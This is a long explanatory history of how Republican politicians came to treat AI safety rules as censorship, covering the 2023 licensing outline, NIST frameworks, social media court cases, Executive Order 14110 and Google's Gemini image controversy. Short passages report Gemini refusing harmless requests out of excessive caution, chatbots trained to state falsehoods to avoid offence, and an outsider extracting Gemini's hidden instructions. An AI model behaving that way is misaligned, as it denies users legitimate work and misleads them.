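# How Republicans came to treat AI safety as censorship and "woke AI", 2023 to 2026

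## What the 2023 licensing proposal said

AI safety is work to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It became a pressing issue in the United States Congress in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and members of both parties wanted new federal rules. Some favoured a licensing regime that would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain models. Over the next two years, many Republicans, notably Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, came to describe AI safety bodies, measures against bias and rules on risk as control of speech. Critics also began using the phrase "woke AI" for systems that they believed companies had built to favour progressive views on race, gender and politics. Congress has not passed a licensing law. Possible reasons include the speech argument, fear of falling behind China and a general Republican dislike of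 new regulators.

In early September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a plan for a licensing regime called the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The text, on the website of Blumenthal's office, is about 500 words long and has five headings. It was an outline, without the legal definitions, penalties or budget of a bill, and the Senate could not have voted on it. Blumenthal called it a blueprint. At a hearing the following week, he said that the senators had circulated it for comment and that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). The pair introduced no licensing bill that year, but in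 2025 they introduced a bill on testing advanced models, as MacKenzie reported in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

### The five parts

The proposal began with a licensing requirement. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (its example is OpenAI's GPT-4) or models used in "high-risk situations" (its example is facial recognition). To get a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents.

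WIRED, in *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), took the senators' proposal to mean that only licence holders could work on models like GPT-4. But the proposal's wording leaves open whether a company would need the licence before training a model or only before releasing it, and it includes no measure of "sophisticated", such as the computing power used in training. The lack of a measure would soon have mattered, because by mid-2024 several companies had models roughly as capable as GPT-4, and anyone could download some of them. A threshold fixed at GPT-4 would have covered far more than the few firms the senators probably had in mind.

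The oversight body could cooperate with other enforcers and audit companies that sought licences. Blumenthal and Hawley suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general the same enforcement powers. The body would also report on technical developments and on economic effects such as job losses. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against "capture", in which an industry gains influence over its regulator. The outline did not specify the grounds for refusing a licence or how a company could appeal. Anna Lenhart, a doctoral candidate at the University of Maryland who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the plan but told WIRED that she got "a bit stuck" on licensing. She could not see how one body would have the technical and legal knowledge to oversee AI in everything from self-driving cars to housing.

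The second heading dealt with liability. Companies would be liable when their systems breached someone's privacy, violated civil rights or caused some other harm that courts recognise. The oversight body could sue, and so could the people harmed, through a private right of action. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI, and they proposed this in a separate bill as well. Section 230, passed in 1996, shields online services from liability for what their users post. It was unclear who counted as the author of a chatbot's answer, since the company's own system produces it, usually in reply to a user's question. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought, in *Oversight of AI* (2023), that the right to sue could bring a wave of lawsuits. Under the same heading, Blumenthal and Hawley asked for direct bans on harms that had already appeared: sexual deepfakes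 of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

The proposal also called for Congress to use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced AI models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violate human rights. The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but controls on models would have gone further.

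On transparency, developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents. Under the last heading, on consumers and children, companies that use AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and let them ask for a human review. Consumers would control how AI systems used their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face "strict limits".

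The senators' 500-word proposal does not mention bias, misinformation or political opinion. The provisions most closely related to speech are the ban on election interference, the marking of deepfakes and the liability for civil rights violations. But the senators made a licence depend on "risk management" without specifying which risks.

### Four meanings of "safety"

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, pointed out this gap in its response to the licensing framework. It argued that the government would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could license AI developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes voluntary technical standards, had already made a start. On 26 January 2023 it issued an AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had directed it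 to develop, according to NIST's announcement.

The NIST framework is a guide to managing risk for organisations that build or use AI. It divides this work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) reproduces. The system should give accurate and dependable results, be safe, withstand attacks and failures, be accountable and transparent, produce decisions that people can understand, protect privacy, and be "fair with harmful bias managed". Safety and fairness are separate items, but the framework covers both under risk. *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that NIST's account of fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity", and "equity" would become a warning sign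 to conservatives.

No company had to follow any of this, but an agency judging "risk management" could have used the NIST document. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged Congress to build on it when he testified about the Blumenthal–Hawley plan. In July 2024 NIST added a companion profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. DLA Piper (2024) counted twelve risks in it. Four of them each correspond to a different kind of work that people had come to call AI safety.

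Catastrophic-risk testing looks for abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, or escaping human control. NIST's nearest entry covers information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bias mitigation aims to reduce unfair differences in how a system treats or portrays groups of people, and NIST's entry is "harmful bias and homogenization". Limits on misinformation aim to keep a system from producing or spreading false claims, which NIST covers under "information integrity". Refusals of offensive requests stop a system from writing slurs or hateful material, which NIST lists under "dangerous, violent, or hateful content". Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* lists the last three entries alongside environmental impact and data privacy.

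Suppose four people make requests of one AI system, which can write, draw and score applications. The first asks how to make a dangerous bacterium spread more easily through the air. Before releasing the system, the developer has biologists ask it similar questions and judge whether the answers would help an untrained person more than a library would. If so, the developer trains the model to decline and may add a separate program that screens questions and answers. People disagree about how likely such help is to lead to an attack, but hardly anybody wants the system to give it.

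The second person wants a portrait of an eighteenth-century English king. Image models learn from pictures on the web, and without correction they tend to draw doctors as men and cleaners as women. A developer can counter this by instructing the model to vary the race and sex of the people it draws. That is defensible for "a doctor", but it produces a false picture of an English king, and a viewer may well suspect a political motive. A portrait request may also be refused under the rules on offensive content, for example if the sitter is Adolf Hitler or the user wants a racist caricature.

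The third question is whether a COVID-19 vaccine can inflame the heart in teenage boys. A developer worried about misinformation might tune the model to repeat official guidance, attach a caution or change the subject. The difficulty here is who decides what is true, and when. American health agencies later listed heart inflammation as a rare side effect of some of the vaccines, most often in young men. A filter written too early or too broadly would have suppressed a correct statement.

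The fourth applies for a loan, and the bank uses the system to recommend a decision. To mitigate bias, the bank statistically compares results for applicants who have the same income and repayment record but differ in race or sex. All three of NIST's categories of bias apply. Old lending records may reflect past discrimination (systemic bias), they may include too few cases from one group for the system to learn from (statistical bias), and a loan officer may trust the score too readily (human-cognitive bias). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so this part of "woke AI", if the label fits, rests on a law from the 1970s. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, the applicant would also have been told that a machine took part in the decision and could have asked for a person to review it.

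A licence that depended on managing risk could have covered only the bacterium request or all four. The outline allowed both readings, so supporters of licensing could take the narrow one and opponents the broad one.

### The quarrel over social media

In 2020 the large social media platforms announced that they would enforce their rules against false or misleading claims about the pandemic, and they applied similar rules to that year's election. Federal officials talked to the platforms regularly during this period. White House officials pressed them to do more about vaccine misinformation, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged example posts, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) discussed election claims with them. Such informal pressure on private companies is called jawboning. Conservatives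 complained that officials had used it to get lawful posts removed, which the First Amendment barred them from ordering directly.

The complaint gained force in December 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter and gave a group of journalists access to its internal records. Their reports became known as the Twitter Files. One of the journalists, Michael Shellenberger, told a House subcommittee that government agencies, contractors and technology companies had conspired to censor people with disfavoured views. He called this network a "Censorship Industrial Complex" in his *Testimony by Michael Shellenberger to The House Select Subcommittee* (2023).

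The files support a weaker claim than that, though they show a great deal of contact between Twitter and federal agencies. In *Yes, you should be worried about the FBI's relationship with Twitter*, the free-speech group FIRE described monthly meetings that apparently became weekly before the 2020 election, and found that the FBI had flagged obvious jokes about voting on the wrong day. FIRE found this alarming, but thought that flagging posts without making a threat probably does not violate the First Amendment. It also thought the claim of "cash for censorship" was unfounded, because the FBI's payments to Twitter were reimbursement for answering legal requests.

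The journalists' accounts of the best-known episode, Twitter's suppression of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, are hard to reconcile. Shellenberger suggested that FBI warnings about foreign interference had led to the suppression. According to Capitalisn't's *What's actually in the Twitter Files* (2023), Matt Taibbi, who wrote the first instalment, reported that he had seen no evidence of government involvement. In 2023 Twitter's lawyers, by then working for Musk, told a court that the files contained no government demand to remove content, let alone one backed by a threat, according to CNN (2023). Requests to Twitter came from both parties. *Twitter Kept Entire 'Database' of Republican Requests to Censor Posts* (Rawnsley and Suebsaeng, 2023) reported that Trump's White House had tried in 2019 to have a model's insult to the president taken down.

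Better evidence of pressure came from Facebook. In May 2024 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee claimed that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies in response to White House criticism (*Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report*, 2024). They said the White House had leverage because the companies wanted other things from the administration. That August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to the committee's chairman that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company to remove COVID-19 content, including humour and satire, and called the pressure wrong. The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible action but left companies to make their own choices (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to 'censor' some COVID-19 content*, 2024).

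By then the dispute had been through the courts. Missouri and Louisiana, which had Republican attorneys general, sued the Biden administration in 2022, and five social media users joined them. A federal judge in Louisiana ordered several agencies to limit their contacts with the platforms, and the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld a narrower version of the order. The appeals court reasoned that when officials coerce or "significantly encourage" a company to make a decision, that decision becomes an act of the state and is subject to the First Amendment.

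The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* on 26 June 2024. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. The plaintiffs sought an order about future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a government defendant's actions would soon lead at least one platform to restrict at least one of them.

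Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found that they could not. Three doctors complained of restrictions by Twitter and LinkedIn but pointed to White House talks with Facebook. Jill Hines, a health activist from Louisiana, had the strongest case. Facebook had restricted her account after she posted an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers, the subject of the third request above. But Facebook had begun to act against her pages before almost all of its communications with the White House and the CDC. By August 2022, when she joined the case, those communications had become rare, as Howe explained in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*.

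Barrett accepted that officials had played a part in at least some of the platforms' choices, but the Court did not rule on whether that part was lawful, leaving open where persuasion ends and coercion begins. *The Hidden Merits Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, explains that a law requiring censorship is unconstitutional, as is a literal threat of official action, but that officials may properly ask a newspaper to hold back a sensitive story. Most of what happened in 2021 lies between these clear cases. Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined, would have decided the question against the government. He wrote that high officials had "continuously harried and implicitly threatened Facebook" for months.

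Republicans could therefore accurately say that no court had cleared the Biden administration, and Democrats that the Supreme Court had thrown the case out. The lawsuit ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge signs and can enforce. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* (2026), the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA may not threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with punishment to make them remove protected speech, though they may still give companies information and criticise posts in public. None of these platforms is a chatbot. Republican officials had brought the case and a Republican administration settled it, so the decree is weak evidence of what a court would have found after a trial.

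A licence for AI models was alarming to anyone who believed the conservative account, in which the White House had been able to change Facebook's rules on speech merely because Facebook had other business in Washington. An agency that could block a product's release would have had much more leverage, and no need for informal hints. The natural answer is a statute that limits the agency to named dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and forbids it to consider lawful speech. The 2023 outline neither ruled out nor promised such limits.

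### What a bill would have needed

Senators with this worry could block a licensing bill without a majority. Ending Senate debate over an objection takes three-fifths of all senators, or 60 votes when no seat is vacant. In September 2023 Democrats and the independents aligned with them held 51 seats, so even if united they would have needed nine Republican votes. After the 2024 election they held 47 and would have needed thirteen. Budget bills can avoid this threshold through reconciliation, but its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would probably rule out a licence for AI models.

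Most minor bills avoid the whole process by unanimous consent. The leadership asks every office whether it objects, and if none does, the Senate passes the bill at once, without a recorded vote. This works for bills that nobody minds enough to oppose in public, but it gives a single committed opponent as much power to block a bill as forty-one senators.

A bill normally goes through a committee first. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues led the Senate's general work on AI but left most of the drafting to the committees, National Journal reported in *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. The Judiciary Committee and the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee have the strongest claims to an AI bill. Judiciary handles the courts, civil liberties and competition law, so it has an interest in liability and the right to sue.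 Commerce handles technology policy, communications and NIST. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline covered subjects that belong to both. The law firm Akin noted in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) that the outline appeared just before the two committees held separate AI hearings.

The two senators could do a good deal from the Judiciary Committee. It later unanimously approved their bill to ban AI companions for minors, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office reported in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. But the Commerce Committee had good grounds to claim jurisdiction over a new agency to license a technology. Ted Cruz was the senior Republican on Commerce in 2023 and became its chairman in January 2025.

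## Autumn 2023: the first Republican objections

On 12 September 2023 two Senate subcommittees held hearings on AI. Blumenthal and Hawley presented their outline to the Judiciary subcommittee they led, where witnesses argued for licences. In a written statement to the other hearing, held by a Commerce subcommittee, Cruz opposed both licences and a new agency, mainly citing innovation and competition with China. That day he also accused the government of policing speech, but he meant the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which was investigating OpenAI.

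### The case for a licence

Blumenthal began by answering colleagues who thought existing law was enough, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). The country already regulates airlines and drugs, he said, and nobody takes that to mean cars or medical devices need no specific rules.

Microsoft's Brad Smith made the most detailed case for licensing. He thought a licence "indispensable" in some high-risk situations, above all for the most advanced models, though he did not expect it to deal with every problem. He noted that Boeing cannot sell a new aircraft to United Airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it as safe, and said a future GPT model could go through a similar check before release. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether the licence would cover training a model, selling access to it or using it, which the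 published outline had left open. Smith answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy, but that developers might also have to tell an oversight body when a training run began and ended.

Deciding who would need a licence was harder. Smith pointed out that models like GPT-4 were relatively easy to regulate because they were expensive and few. But a university researcher might build a small, cheap model that did only four things well, one of which was helping to create a new virus. A rule based on size or cost would miss that model, while a rule based on ability would require the government to examine many more models. Smith called this one of the hard questions and did not claim to have an answer. He also warned against a licence that only a few big companies could get, although Microsoft, as OpenAI's main investor, would have been one of them.

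William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, accepted that high-risk uses might need "enhanced licensing". He was much less worried about advanced models themselves, and dismissed uncontrollable general intelligence as science fiction. He wanted rules on how models were used because he doubted that the government could control who built them. A large model fits on a USB drive, and developers can train one in any country. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought most current policy too weak and asked for outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. He supported bias mitigation but said it was very hard to agree on what an unbiased system would be, a difficulty conservatives later used to argue against bias mitigation altogether.

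Hawley had put his name to the outline but hardly argued for licensing at the hearing. He said Congress had handed social media to the biggest corporations in the world, with disastrous results for children and elections, and must not do so again. He then pressed Smith on why Microsoft let 13-year-olds use its Bing chatbot, which had urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. When Smith said that with a licence parents would not have to rely on trust, Hawley replied that no such obligation existed yet and again asked him to promise to keep children off the chatbot. He spent his remaining time on jobs and on Microsoft's research centres in China. He supported regulation because he distrusted large technology companies, and licensing was only one way to act on that distrust.

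The other Republicans who spoke were cautious or had other concerns. John Kennedy of Louisiana said that Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a good AI bill and preferred small steps. He and the Democrat Brian Schatz proposed telling consumers when they were dealing with AI and who owned it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about Chinese influence campaigns and surveillance. Neither Kennedy nor Blackburn described a licence as censorship.

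The First Amendment did come up in a discussion of faked election videos. Dally said that AI-generated content is speech and that banning it would set a dangerous precedent. Smith preferred labelling an altered video of a presidential candidate to taking it down, because he thought companies that removed such videos would be acting as censors. But that same day, Hawley and another Republican, Susan Collins of Maine, had joined two Democrats in introducing a bill to ban deceptive AI content in elections. So in September 2023, some Republicans were willing to restrict AI-generated speech, at least when it misrepresented a candidate.

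### Cruz's two arguments

The Commerce hearing was about transparency. Its witnesses included a computer scientist, the head of the human rights group WITNESS and representatives of two technology trade associations (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives* reproduces the statement Cruz submitted.

He wrote that both parties chose in the 1990s to avoid heavy government intervention in the internet, and that the United States ended up with the world's most successful internet companies while Europe, which regulated early, did not. He feared that Washington was now copying Europe because of "Terminator-style fearmongering" about weapons and murderous machines. The "extremely onerous" proposals he listed included licensing regimes, a new agency to police computer code and compulsory impact assessments modelled on the National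 Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. He argued that start-ups would struggle most with such duties and that delay would help China.

Cruz named misinformation, discrimination and security as "challenges" posed by AI but had "a hard time viewing them as existential risks, or even worthy of new regulation". He thought Congress understood AI too poorly to regulate it well and should first enforce laws that already applied, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

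Cruz mentioned speech only once in the statement, when he listed government "influence over speech and content issues" among the things the country had avoided in the 1990s. In a statement that Cruz's release also quoted, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, came closer to a speech argument, warning that compulsory audits of algorithms could lead to "significant political meddling in speech platforms". The libertarian Cato Institute asked for rules aimed at particular harms that were certain or very likely to be catastrophic or irreversible, a standard that could in principle have allowed a narrow law on biological weapons, for example.

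In his statement, Cruz answered part of the case for licensing. As he said, existing civil rights law covers a lender that uses AI to discriminate. But neither of the laws he named would require a developer to check whether a model can help someone produce a pathogen. On that risk, he ridiculed the more extreme scenarios and warned generally about panics over new technology, citing weaving machines and typewriters. Past panics justify some scepticism, but they are weak evidence about any particular danger.

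Before the hearing, Cruz made his speech argument in a letter to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Seeks Answers on FTC's Lawless Attempt at Regulating AI* quotes at length. He said in the letter that he had written it with ChatGPT's help. The FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information, and the demand had leaked in July. FTC staff had briefed the committee on 2 June. By Cruz's account, they were looking for ways to tell whether AI training data was biased, discriminatory or contained "misinformation", and they gave vague answers when the committee raised the concern that the agency might become the "speech police".

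He argued that language models learn from text people have written, most of which the First Amendment protects, so an agency that judges this text for bias or misinformation is judging protected speech. In his view, Congress had never authorised the FTC to do this and might not have the power to. He concluded that the FTC should act only on harm from a product's use, as it usually had, and not on the model's design.

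One of Cruz's complaints was about the word "safety". The FTC had asked OpenAI about the "safety challenges" described in the company's report on GPT-4. OpenAI had used that heading for a wide range of problems, from help with weapons and cyberattacks to "harms of representation", such as stereotyping, and "disinformation". Cruz singled out the last two as speech-based harms. He had a fair point about the categories, which OpenAI itself had mixed. His account of the investigation was more one-sided, because the FTC was also asking about leaked user data and false statements about real people, which are more ordinary matters for a consumer protection agency.

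### Musk and Andreessen

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, had been making a version of this complaint for months. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, he wrote on Twitter that training AI "to be woke", which he equated with lying, was deadly. He repeated the charge to the Fox News host Tucker Carlson in April 2023 and said he would build a "maximum truth-seeking" alternative. He founded xAI that July, and in November it released a chatbot, Grok, which he promoted as less politically correct.

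Musk was objecting to how developers adjust a chatbot after its initial training. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing. The developer then has people rate its answers and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. If the raters reward tact or a favoured political view over accuracy, the model will learn to give false answers. But developers also use this process to teach a model to refuse some requests, such as one for a bomb recipe. Musk's objection is strong where a chatbot states something untrue to avoid offence, and weaker where it refuses to answer, because refusing is not lying.

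Musk still wanted the government involved. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in September he told reporters after Schumer's closed forum on AI that the industry needed a referee. He thought a machine that had learned to lie was a danger to humanity, so his attack on "woke" chatbots was part of his case for AI safety.

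Marc Andreessen drew the opposite conclusion. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so he had money at stake. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, he argued that technology is the main source of human welfare and that AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. He said that slowing AI down therefore causes deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". But a few months spent finding out whether a model helps terrorists could also save lives, and Andreessen did not compare the lives saved by delay with the lives lost.

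Andreessen also wrote in the manifesto that a campaign against technology had gone on for sixty years under names that included "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Existential risk means a threat to humanity's survival, and "trust and safety" is the industry's name for the departments that moderate content on social media. People in these fields often disagree about what matters, but he treated them as one opponent.

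Marc Andreessen had already linked AI safety to censorship in a June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that limits on social media began with material almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse images, and that officials and activists then demanded limits on "hate speech" and "misinformation" as well. He expected AI to go the same way, with worse results, because people would come to use it for nearly everything. He also attacked licensing on economic grounds. He compared supporters of AI regulation to those of Prohibition, who included both sincere believers and bootleggers who profited from the ban. He counted the heads of large AI companies who asked for regulation among the bootleggers, since a licence would protect them from competitors.

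Andreessen's argument came closer than any other that autumn to the later Republican one. But he was not a Republican politician. He had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016 and did not endorse Donald Trump until July 2024. His prediction about speech depends on whether limiting one kind of content leads to limits on others. The social media disputes were some evidence that it does, but they did not involve a statute with a fixed list of dangers.

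### The executive order and the Safety Institute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. A president cannot create a licensing system for private companies without Congress, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require information from industry for national defence. Under the order, companies had to report certain AI work to the Commerce Department but did not need its permission to do it.

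The duty applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples, all catastrophic risks that are not matters of political opinion: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

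Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the higher threshold, so the order would not have covered the model Blumenthal and Hawley had used as their example. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

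A company above the threshold had to report its training plans, its protection against theft, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do something harmful. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the order named four subjects for them: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, a model's ability to copy itself, and the use of tools "to influence real or virtual events". Only the last could plausibly have extended to political persuasion, and the order did not explain it further.

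The equity provisions were in a different part of the order. Biden wrote that AI policy must be consistent with his administration's commitment to "advancing equity and civil rights". He directed the attorney general to coordinate civil rights enforcement against discrimination by automated systems and to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. He directed the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring, and the housing department to give similar advice on tenant screening. Other departments were to look at the software that helps decide who gets public benefits.

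Republicans would later cite this language as proof that the order was ideological. But most of the tasks concerned decisions about jobs, homes and prison, had little to do with what a chatbot may say, and largely involved applying civil rights laws of the kind that Cruz had recommended in September. Conservatives' more serious legal objection was that "equity" often means comparing results between groups. They dispute how far the law forbids a neutral rule merely because its results are unequal. That dispute is much older than AI and does not depend on the First Amendment.

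NIST's tasks combined the two kinds of work. It had 270 days to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework, guidelines for red-team testing, and benchmarks for dangerous abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology. The Commerce Department also had to report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content. The order defined red-teaming as a search for flaws that included "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so the term could cover both tests for bias and tests for whether a model would help with a weapon.

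Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 1 November, as the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The administration placed the institute inside NIST to develop tests for advanced models and evaluate them. Like the rest of NIST, it could not license or block a model, and companies would work with it voluntarily. Its main purpose was to study dangerous abilities, but the White House also gave it work on marking AI-generated content and on reducing "harmful algorithmic discrimination". The institute's first announcement thus included wording that an opponent of "woke AI" could object to, although nothing in it concerned political opinions. Trump revoked the executive order, which had not created the institute, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

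### Hawley's Section 230 bill

Of the two senators' AI proposals, only the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act came before the full Senate that year. They had introduced it on 14 June, before their licensing outline. Josh Hawley's office described it in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies* (2023) as a way for consumers to protect themselves from harmful AI content such as deepfakes. The bill would not have created an agency, licence or test.

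The bill would have removed Section 230 protection where the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the online service, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*. R Street gave the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza. ChatGPT refused, but if it had complied, OpenAI could not have used Section 230 to have a lawsuit dismissed under the bill. The bill would not have created a new offence, so Danza would still have had to prove his case under ordinary defamation law.

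The word "involves" made the bill broader than this example. A social network might use generative AI to translate or summarise a user's post. If someone sued over the post, they could argue that the claim involved generative AI, and the network could lose its protection. A bill that covered only what the AI added would have avoided this.

On 11 December, two days before Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill, opponents wrote to Schumer and the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell. The letter, the R Street Institute's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023), called the bill a threat to "freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation". TechFreedom organised it, and signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, as Akin Gump reported in *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining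 Section 230* (2023). The coalition wanted to protect platforms' freedom to moderate content, whereas Republicans were complaining that social media platforms moderated too much.

Hawley used censorship as an argument for his bill. On the Senate floor on 13 December, he said that the technology companies "censor the living daylights out of anybody they don't like" while the government protected them (Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023). He considered Section 230 a public subsidy and thought companies that silenced people did not deserve to have it extended to AI. He then asked for unanimous consent.

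The Washington Examiner reported in *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) that Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. Cohen (2023), in *Senate Rejects Bill Stripping Section 230 Protections for AI in Landmark Vote*, reported that Cruz was concerned about a lack of debate on the bill. Despite that headline, the Senate did not vote, so we can't tell from this episode how many Republicans agreed with Hawley or with Cruz.

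The bill's history supports Cruz's procedural objection that it had not been debated. The Senate had referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction, and ProPublica's *S.1993* lists no action after that. Hawley's request would have bypassed that committee, Cruz's own, with no hearing on the bill's wording or chance to amend it. Cruz also gave other reasons. The technology blog Techdirt, which opposed the bill, judged most of his reasoning misleading in *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* but conceded that he made a few good points. It was also surprised that he was the one to object, since it regarded him as a source of much of the conservative case against Section 230. The Commerce Committee never took up the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

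## Gemini's images and political bias in chatbots

Conservatives had accused chatbots of liberal bias since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, usually by pointing to individual text answers. In February 2024 they could point to images as well. Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot early that month, and about three weeks later it had to switch off the feature that generated images of people.

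### What Gemini drew

In one viral post on X, Gemini had responded to a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" with a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man who was not white, The Washington Post (2024) reported. The same post showed an Indian woman and a Black man as popes. Other users asked for German soldiers from the 1930s and got none who were white, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reported that requests for a "glamour shot" of a couple worked for Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but not for white ones.

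It is unclear how often this happened. Before Google paused the feature, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for images of people, including a handsome man, an engineer and a teacher, and got white people. The newspaper also defended some of the images, noting that several Black cardinals were contenders for the papacy and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. These points do not apply to the images of the founding fathers or the German soldiers.

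On 21 February Google said that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". It paused images of people the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), published on 23 February, senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan described two faults in the feature. Google had tuned it to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and may not want, for example, football players all of one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. The tuning would explain the images of the founding fathers, and the caution would explain the missing white couples.

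Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo on 27 February that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) reproduced the memo.

### How a prompt became a picture

Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked. The usual explanation, that Gemini rewrote users' requests, comes from outsiders. McKay reports in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, had found a way to make Gemini reveal its hidden instructions and observed that it added ethnicities to users' prompts. Platformer also attributed the images to rewritten prompts.

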